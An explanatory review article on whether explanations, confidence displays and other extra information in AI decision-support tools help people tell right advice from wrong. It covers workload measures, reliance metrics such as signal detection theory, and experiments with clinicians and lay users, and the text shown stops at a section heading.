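# When AI explanations cost more than they help: information overload and overreliance

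## What does an AI system show besides its answer, and what is that meant to achieve?

AI decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor, loan officer, pilot or lawyer. Most of these systems also show reasons, confidence figures, warnings or some view of how the software reached its output, usually to help the person tell good advice from bad. These additions take time to read, and they can make bad advice look better than it is.

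Suppose an emergency doctor has two minutes for a chest X-ray. The software shows a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 87 percent. It also shows a coloured patch on the left lung, marking the part of the image that most influenced the output, and a paragraph of about 150 words on why the image fits pneumonia better than heart failure. Reading the paragraph at an ordinary speed takes roughly a third of the two minutes, and the doctor still has to look at the X-ray and the patient.

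### What the screen can hold

Each item on that screen has many precedents. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 published designs for health professionals and counted 15 kinds of information. Some describe the patient, such as lab values and how they compare with other patients' values. Some concern the output, such as the prediction, the confidence figure and the model's general accuracy. Designers also include normal ranges for blood tests, published studies, and notes on the model's training data.

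An explanation is anything on the screen that justifies or accounts for one particular output, such as a coloured patch on a patient's lung scan. Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example with a chart of the lab values that matter most across all patients.

The main kinds are easiest to compare when they all concern the same case. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a loan-approval screen that allows this. The user sees eleven facts about an applicant, the software's prediction (accept or reject), its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy on applications that the researchers had held back from training. One of four explanations can then join them:

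- Example cases: the three most similar applicants in the training data, with the software's prediction for each. Colour marks the facts on which they differ from the present applicant.
- Feature weights: a bar for each of the eleven facts, whose length and direction show how far that fact pushed the output towards acceptance or rejection.
- An if-then rule: a few conditions under which the model almost always gives this output, with one figure for how reliably the rule predicts the output and another for how many applicants it covers.
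- Counterfactuals: three altered versions of the applicant for whom the prediction would have come out the other way.

Feature highlights, like the patch on the lung, are feature weights displayed on an image or a text. A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. *MetaExplainer* (2025) defines a rationale as an explanation that gives the "why" of a decision in a form that lay users can follow. This makes it the easiest type to approach, though it takes the longest to read.

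None of these explanations is guaranteed to describe what the model computed. Fok and Weld point out that the popular methods for producing feature weights work after the fact on models too complicated to inspect, so they approximate the model's reasoning. A user checking the advice may therefore have to question the explanation too.

Uncertainty displays show how likely the output is to be right, using a number, range, phrase or set of options. A confidence figure of 87 percent for pneumonia gives no reason for the diagnosis, though some writers, including Fok and Weld, class such displays as explanations. Confidence is also easy to confuse with accuracy, which describes the software's general record. On Cau and Spano's screens, accuracy was 83 percent for every applicant, while confidence ranged from 9 to 85 percent depending on the case. Confidence figures have a natural appeal for professionals.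 An obstetrician told Sheng and colleagues that other clinicians, when asked for an opinion, also say how sure they are of it.

Warnings are the simplest display, since an alert is either on or off. Users have to trust them in two ways, by acting when the alarm sounds and by being willing to take no precautions while it is silent.

### Transparency levels

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tend to sort displays by how much of the machine's activity they show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a widely used scheme, written for the US Army Research Laboratory with robots and unmanned vehicles in mind. The scheme's three levels follow what a person needs to do to keep up with a changing situation: notice what is there, understand it and foresee what comes next.

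Level 1 covers what the system is doing and intends to do. On a map, for instance, a dashed line can mark the software's proposed route and turn solid once the operator confirms it. Level 2 covers the system's reasons. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, the vehicles that could reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well that vehicle's equipment suits the job. An operator can then see why the software did not choose the closest vehicle. Level 3 covers what the system predicts, for instance a probability of success with a range around it, or a record of past errors. In the doctor's case, the patch and the paragraph belong to level 2 and the confidence figure to level 3.

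Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate aspects, not as a scale on which higher is better. They write that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) applies this idea to current AI agents, stating that a user who knows the task well can infer the agent's intent from very little information, while planning and uncertain phases call for more.

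Other researchers divide transparency differently. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) describes a four-level version by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which a "very high" level adds further information on outcomes and uncertainty. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) presents the three levels alongside a scheme by Lyons that uses dimensions instead of levels, including the machine's intent, its task, its analysis and its model of the human operator. Participants in two studies of "more transparency" may therefore have seen quite different information.

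### The hope behind the displays

These displays are meant to help users follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the goal is not to increase trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, people should trust the system less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on this goal and adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, which differs from following more or less of the advice regardless of whether it is correct.

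The field has a small vocabulary for how this goes right or wrong, and it helps to keep the words apart.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person with their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For example, a doctor trusts the software if they believe it usually reads X-rays well.

Reliance is a behaviour, so a doctor who writes "pneumonia" in the record because the software displayed it is relying on the software, whatever the doctor feels about it. In each case, the doctor either follows the advice (adherence) or decides against it (override). Trust makes adherence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system but leave it off because they have no time to engage it, while Raees and Papangelis describe people who distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

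Overreliance means following wrong advice. For example, an AI system might diagnose pneumonia in a patient who has heart failure, and the doctor might follow it and prescribe antibiotics. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses the software's diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient who has it. Lee and See report that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of using them.

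Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. A doctor who expects nine right answers in ten from software that gives seven is poorly calibrated. Trust can also be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks. If the software is excellent on fractures and poor on early pneumonia, a doctor who trusts it moderately on both will trust it too little on fractures and too much on pneumonia. The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it attaches to the system as a whole and not to its particular functions.

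Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. If a doctor reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, the software 85, and the two together 90, they have achieved it. A joint score of 83 would be better than the doctor's alone but worse than the software's. Fok and Weld also count decisions that use fewer resources as better performance, which matters when the doctor's time is scarce.

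Researchers often blur these distinctions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often users agree with the AI's predictions. This count is a weak measure of either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the doctor had already settled on pneumonia before seeing the AI's answer, agreement doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the AI. A better measurement needs at least two rates, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes for lawyers who use AI tools: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

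### Workload and how to measure it

The user's attention is also at stake. Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. This definition closely follows one by Eggemeier and colleagues, quoted in *Dual Frequency Head Maps*. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload* and found none that the field as a whole accepts, though researchers have gone on measuring workload without one.

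The most common instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s at one of NASA's research centres. After a task, people rate six things on a line with 20 divisions: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (from good to poor), effort and frustration. Each mark becomes a number from 0 to 100. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of the six and pick, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks an item, from 0 to 5, is its weight. According to NASA's manual, the overall score is then

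workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Suppose the doctor rates time pressure at 90, mental demand at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 50, performance at 40 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. The weighted ratings add up to 1,040, which is divided by the total weight of 15 to give a score of about 69. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, as *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* describes, which would give this doctor a score of about 53. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, so a reader comparing studies needs to know which version each one used.

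Questionnaires given during a task interrupt it, and those given afterwards rely on memory. People also misjudge their own mental state.

A secondary task can measure mental workload without asking the doctor about it. For example, the doctor might press a button whenever a tone sounds while reading the screen, and slower presses would suggest that the screen leaves less attention to spare. The method assumes that mental resources are limited. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* summarizes a theory by Wickens in which performance drops when two tasks compete for the same resource, and reading and listening draw partly on different ones. Response times to a tone may therefore not reflect all of the load that a dense page of text imposes.

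Pupils widen when people think harder, starting 100 to 200 milliseconds after the mental work begins. Researchers usually report the change as a percentage of the baseline diameter, so a pupil that goes from 4.0 to 4.4 millimetres has widened by 10 percent. Bend, Gödker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, list other things that change pupil size, including lighting, screen brightness, caffeine, lack of sleep and emotion. Brightness is a problem for studies of explanations because a white page of text next to a dark X-ray will shrink the pupil on its own. One remedy, shown in *Cognition in the cockpit*, is to record the baseline under the same screen lighting as the task.

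Fixations (moments when the gaze stays on one spot) can in principle help researchers distinguish a difficult explanation from a crowded screen, which pupil size cannot do. Hard thinking tends to produce fewer and longer fixations, whereas a crowded scene tends to produce more and shorter ones. Blink rates are harder to interpret because they rise in some demanding tasks and fall in others, as Bend and colleagues report.

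### Two costs

The extra material on the doctor's screen can do harm in two ways. The processing cost is the time and effort it takes beyond what the bare answer would have taken. The persuasion cost is wrong advice that the user accepts because of the material and would otherwise have overridden. Both are defined by comparison with the bare answer, so a doctor who would have accepted a wrong "pneumonia" diagnosis without the extra material has overrelied on the system, but that error is not a persuasion cost.

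Designers expected that showing more information would add to operators' workload. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that workload should rise with the amount of information, because operators have more to read, and suggested integrated graphics and ready-made calculations to offset part of it. In the worst case, reading leaves operators too little time or attention to make the decision, which is information overload. The risk that the display persuades operators to rely on the system too much is more awkward for designers, because it directly undermines the display's purpose.

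People can take in an AI's explanation without being persuaded by it, and they can be persuaded by an explanation they haven't taken in. For example, a doctor who makes the effort to read the whole explanation may notice that it describes a shadow that is not on the X-ray, and override the AI's advice.

The opposite case, in which the doctor doesn't read the explanation, is more worrying. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in some cases regardless of the explanation's quality. They also discuss the hypothesis that many people do not engage with explanations at all, though this is one of several that could account for disappointing results and should not carry too much weight. If both are true, the doctor could see that there is a paragraph, take it as a sign that the software has good grounds, and accept the diagnosis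 without reading the explanation. The doctor might then prescribe antibiotics for heart failure, and a workload questionnaire would register almost nothing because the doctor finished early and felt no strain.

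## How can better judgement be told apart from more agreement?

Persuasion shows up in what people decide, but only once somebody sorts those decisions by whether the advice was right. For a question with two possible answers, there are four outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Mistake (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Mistake (overreliance) | Correct decision |

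Let F be the share of right advice that users follow, and V the share of wrong advice that they override. If the AI is right in a fraction p of cases, the accuracy of users and AI together is

accuracy = p·F + (1 − p)·V

When there are more than two possible answers, the formula gives too high a figure, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may still choose another wrong one.

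Users whose judgement improves can raise F or V without lowering the other, while users who simply agree more raise F and lower V. Most AI systems are right more often than wrong, so F has more weight in the formula, and agreeing more can also improve accuracy.

### An experiment with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed this in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, to judge whether the asking price of each of 16 cars was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right about 12 of the 16 cars.

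The researchers showed half of the participants only the model's overall verdict. The other half also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Within each half, 60 people got a rationale of one or two sentences for every verdict they saw, and 60 got none. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all decisions, with small rounding differences.

| Display | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
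|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Participants shown the richest display followed 77.4 percent of the AI's correct advice, up from 67.8 percent with the sparsest, but the share of its errors they caught fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. Because the AI was right 75 percent of the time, overall accuracy still rose by about 5 points (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

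The fall in V is the less certain of the two changes. Each group saw only 240 pieces of wrong advice, and a test across all four groups found no reliable difference in how they handled it, though the difference on right advice was clear. No group matched the AI's own score of 75 percent, which a participant could have reached by accepting every verdict.

If people behaved the same way with a worse AI, the gain would shrink. It disappears when p × 9.6 equals (1 − p) × 8.4, at an AI accuracy (p) of about 47 percent. At 40 percent, the richest display would leave users about 1.2 points worse off. Software with good average accuracy can still be that inaccurate on one type of case, such as early pneumonia. Users might become warier as they see more errors, so this calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

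### Explanations and separate verdicts had different effects

When the researchers pooled the displays with and without separate verdicts, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. Participants with explanations followed 74.6 percent of right advice, compared with 69.9 percent for those without. They overrode 37.7 percent of wrong advice, compared with 40.0 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So explanations on their own raised accuracy without measurably reducing how often participants caught errors.

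This is a point in their favour, but it doesn't show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The estimate for error catching is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a 31 percent drop in the odds of catching an error to a 20 percent rise.

Participants who saw the separate verdicts followed more of the right advice (74.7 percent, up from 69.8) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8 percent, down from 41.9). Both differences were statistically significant. Their accuracy was 2.2 points higher, which was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more, so a small benefit remains possible.

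Mishra and colleagues found that showing participants a disagreement between the two separate verdicts barely changed how often they overrode wrong advice. They overrode 46.7 percent of it when they could see the disagreement and 46.2 percent when they couldn't. The researchers had expected separate verdicts to help most in these cases, because a disagreement could warn the user to look again. Seeing the verdicts agree had a larger effect, reducing the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5 percent to 25.0 percent.

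Participants had no good reason to find matching verdicts reassuring. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, and both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants also got no feedback that could have taught them this. The results did not support three of the four preregistered predictions, including the prediction that written explanations would make the separate verdicts more useful.

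### Accuracy from blind agreement

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relationship between following advice and being right. They consider a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all and follows a share A of it, as if by drawing lots. For this user F equals A and V equals 1 − A, so the accuracy formula becomes

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A

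On a task with two possible answers, if the AI is right more than half the time, users who can't tell its good advice from its bad still become more accurate by following it more often. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, such users score 50 percent by following half of its advice, 58 percent by following 70 percent of it, and 70 percent by following all of it. Mishra and colleagues call this the blind-adherence paradox.

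In the used-car study, participants followed about 65 percent of all advice with the sparsest display and about 74 percent with the richest. By the same formula, users who made that change without telling good advice from bad would have gained about 4.6 points. Better discrimination would then account for roughly half a point of the 5.1-point gain.

Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) in which the AI was right about 67 percent of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed 85.9 percent of its advice and got 61.5 percent of decisions right. By the formula, they would have got 62.5 percent right if they had followed the same share of advice but chosen at random which advice to follow.

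Even complementary performance can occur by chance in a small sample. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven of ten cases right, a user who follows its advice on seven cases chosen at random has an 18 percent chance of beating it. But a user who overrides the AI too often cannot beat it, however well they choose which advice to follow. When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, this applies to anyone who follows 80 percent of its advice or less.

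### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides separate measures of how well users tell right advice from wrong (discrimination) and how readily they agree in general. In this model, each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the user. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. The user sets a threshold and follows all advice that seems sounder than that.

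Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how much sounder right advice seems than wrong advice on average, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold for accepting advice relative to the midpoint between the two averages. An informative display increases sensitivity. A merely persuasive display has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so people accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

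Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice by counting right advice followed as a hit and wrong advice followed as a false alarm. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting advice.

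For the used cars, the hit rate is F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − V. With the sparsest display, these are 67.8 and 56.2 percent, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.31 and a bias (c) of about −0.31. With the richest display, they are 77.4 and 64.6 percent, giving a d′ of about 0.38 and a c of about −0.56. Sensitivity rose only slightly, while the bias towards accepting nearly doubled. Both d′ values are low, since a user who followed 84 percent of right advice and 16 percent of wrong advice would have a d′ of about 2.

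These figures describe whole groups and would be much less reliable for a single participant, who saw only four wrong verdicts. A participant who overrode none of them would have a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends estimating sensitivity over several sets of cases and applying the usual correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the total, turning four out of four into 90 percent.

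Explanations do not always produce the used-car pattern. Berger and colleagues fitted their model to about 50,000 decisions from earlier experiments, which covered 16 versions of explained advice, and found no clear overall change in either sensitivity or bias. They also found that people often accept too little advice. In ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI when it was right switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, so a display that made them agree more often would have helped them.

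The threshold can also shift while accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A hit meant spotting a theme that was there, so the threshold, c, measures how much evidence people needed before saying "present", not how readily they took advice. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

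How readily users should accept AI advice depends on how bad it is to follow wrong advice compared with overriding right advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a threshold for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes, and gives a formula for the best threshold. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, users should override only when what they see is at least three times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If following wrong advice is nine times as bad as overriding right advice, that figure drops from three to one third, and a fairly weak suspicion is enough to override. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it suits decisions about used cars better than decisions about heart failure.

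### What the user would have decided alone

F and V, like a simple count of agreement, ignore what users thought before they saw the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They discard every case in which the first answer matched the advice and calculate two rates from the rest:

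- Relative AI reliance: when the user started out wrong and the AI was right, how often the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: when the user started out right and the AI was wrong, how often the user kept the right answer.

Suppose a doctor misreads ten X-rays that the software reads correctly, and changes the diagnosis on four of them. The same doctor correctly reads five X-rays that the software gets wrong, and keeps the original diagnosis on four. The doctor's relative AI reliance is 40 percent and relative self-reliance is 80 percent. A perfect score is 100 percent on both.

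Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced it. Highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which was not a significant change.

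The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people agree, since agreeing more with all advice, right or wrong, would also have lowered self-reliance significantly. That conclusion is a little too strong, because each of these rates has a margin of error of about 3 points and a modest fall in self-reliance could have gone unnoticed. Still, as with explanations in the used-car experiment, people accepted more of the right advice and did not get measurably worse at catching errors.

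The measure can also reveal a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with example cases produced higher relative AI reliance than feature weights did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide, and the drop in self-reliance could have been anywhere from 1 to 25 percent.

Asking for a first answer has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. The two rates also leave out every case in which the user and the AI start with the same wrong answer. For example, a doctor and an AI may both mistake heart failure for pneumonia. If the AI's explanation reassures the doctor, who might otherwise have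 had second thoughts, neither rate will reflect that effect.

### What accuracy and trust scores miss

Overall accuracy depends on both F and V, so neither can be worked out from accuracy alone. In an example adapted from Schoeffer and colleagues, two users each get advice on ten cases, and the advice is right in seven. The first user follows three pieces of right advice and overrides the rest, including all three wrong pieces. The second follows nine pieces of advice, including all three wrong ones, and overrides one that was right. Both users make six correct decisions. Yet 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used accuracy as a measure, often alongside others.

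Trust questionnaires are a worse measure of judgement, because they ask about the system as a whole, while overreliance happens in particular cases. They also don't predict very well how much advice people follow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on the AI accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they took its advice. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was nearly the same with highlighted words (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45), but the rate of switching to correct advice was nine percentage points higher with them.

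A better questionnaire would not solve this, because a doctor who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis usually believes it is right and will rate the software as if it had been right.

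## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice?

Explanations sometimes lead people to accept wrong advice. In several experiments, people followed more wrong advice when it came with an explanation. In others, explanations made no measurable difference, and in a few they made experts more accurate. Most of this evidence concerns explanations in the form of highlighted words, heat maps, feature weights, rules and example cases, not prose from a language model.

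### An AI no better than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted a problem with several earlier studies that had reported that explanations made people more accurate. In nearly all of them, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 percent alone and 75 percent with help, while the AI scored 87 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, even blind agreement raises the person's accuracy.

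The researchers therefore picked tasks on which the AI and untrained people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others judged 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews, while people in a pilot were right on 87 percent of the beer reviews and 85 percent of the book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65 percent and people scored 67 percent. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. For the reviews, extra pay started at 90 percent accuracy, so anyone who only copied the AI would miss it.

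On each task, one group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw some kind of explanation. For reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No software at the time could explain an LSAT answer well, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option. Participants therefore saw a competent human argument even when the AI recommended a wrong option.

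On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent with highlighted words added as an explanation. In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference.

The results were different when Bansal and colleagues analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suspect this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot. Participants may have started ignoring the AI after a few obvious errors. Among those whose comments the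 researchers analysed, 30 percent said they mostly ignored it on book reviews, compared with 23 percent on beer reviews and 11 percent on LSAT questions.

The study is famous for this split, but the split is weaker evidence than the overall result. The researchers tested the overall differences for significance but describe the split mainly from a chart, and each participant saw only seven or eight wrong answers. The split is consistent with the used-car experiment, where the richest display increased adherence to both right and wrong advice.

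### Adaptive explanations

Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce reliance on wrong advice. In their pilot, people relied less on wrong answers when the screen highlighted evidence for both sentiments, not just the one the AI had chosen. But they also benefited less from the AI's advice when it was right. The researchers combined the two displays into an adaptive explanation. When the AI's confidence was above about 89 percent, the screen highlighted only the words that supported its answer. Below that level, it also highlighted the words that supported the other sentiment.

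As intended, in low-confidence cases people agreed with the AI less often with this design than when they saw only one side. Their overall accuracy did not improve.

The mix of cases helps explain why. The threshold split the 50 reviews evenly. The AI got 24 right and 1 wrong in the high-confidence half, and 18 right and 7 wrong in the low-confidence half. So even where the AI was unsure, people who grew equally suspicious of all its answers would reject between two and three right ones for every wrong one. The second set of highlights gave them a general reason for doubt but didn't show them which answers to doubt. The one high-confidence mistake came with one-sided highlights and nothing to prompt people to check it.

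Better explanations did not help either. In one version for the reviews, a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand. Participants who saw these phrases were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, though on beer reviews more of them called the AI's help useful (70 percent compared with 57 percent).

### A flat average can hide a persuasion cost

Discussions of this research often combine the claim that explanations bring no benefit on average with the claim that they make people accept more wrong advice, but either can be true without the other.

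If the AI is right 84 percent of the time, a one-point rise in the share of right advice that people follow offsets a fall of 5.25 points in the share of wrong advice that they override (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when explanations lead people to accept much more wrong advice. It would also stay the same if nobody read the explanations.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People did better with explained advice than with no AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. The comparison with no AI includes the effect of the advice itself, so it is weak evidence about explanations. Haag (2026), in a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, notes that some studies report improvements while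 others report negligible or negative effects.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The task, and whether the person or the AI was better at it, mattered more. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations did best when people alone outperformed the AI alone and when the task was to create content.

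*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that participants in these experiments rarely get help learning, so they cannot adapt how they use the AI. This objection is reasonable, since people cannot learn which explanations to distrust without finding out which answers were wrong. But when Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every decision, explanations still brought no overall gain.

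These averages don't settle the second claim, because testing it requires results split by whether the advice was right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports results split this way, and they count against the claim. In the study, 300 people predicted either a person's income bracket from census data or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an if-then rule that explained it. Each person judged 50 cases and got feedback on every one.

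The rule did not significantly change accuracy, did not make people follow the AI more, and barely affected how long they took. With or without it, participants followed right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones. The rule may have had little effect because many people paid little attention to the AI at all. Of the 135 participants who saw predictions and described a usable strategy, 80 mentioned the facts of the case but not the AI.

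### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

One might expect hospital clinicians to read explanations more critically than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

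Each clinician saw six AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had most influenced each prediction. For the age-biased model, these maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This should have been a very easy test of whether explanations help people notice bad reasoning.

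Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points was not significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

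The wrong advice in this trial harmed clinicians' diagnoses, and the heat maps neither undid that harm nor clearly added to it. People often cite the trial as proof that explanations cause overreliance, but it doesn't show that. The University of Michigan's press account of the trial, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, correctly uses "despite" in its title. The result is nonetheless a problem for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as open as possible so that clinicians can review it. Clinicians in this trial had the chance to review it, and many still accepted a diagnosis based on the patient's bones.

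### Giving up a right answer

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer for an AI's wrong advice. Two hundred participants judged, without feedback, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. About half of them also saw feature weights. The model was originally 98 percent accurate, so the researchers altered its input until it was right only half the time.

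On average, participants gave up a right answer about once in the twelve tasks and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. The AI therefore left each person with roughly 0.4 fewer correct decisions, as one might expect from advice no better than a coin toss.

The researchers then modelled how explanations might contribute. Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with giving up more right answers. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. On the model's scale, the harmful effect through these two attitudes is 0.428 and the protective effect is −0.255, which leaves a net harm of 0.173.

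That is a plausible account of how an explanation could both help and mislead the same person, but it is weak evidence that explanations cause harm, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They used a questionnaire after the task to measure how transparent, competent or responsible the AI seemed, and a person who had just followed the AI's advice had a reason to call it competent.

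Comparing the two groups directly is more informative. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which works out to about 1.1 right answers given up per person with explanations and 0.85 without. A gap that small could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

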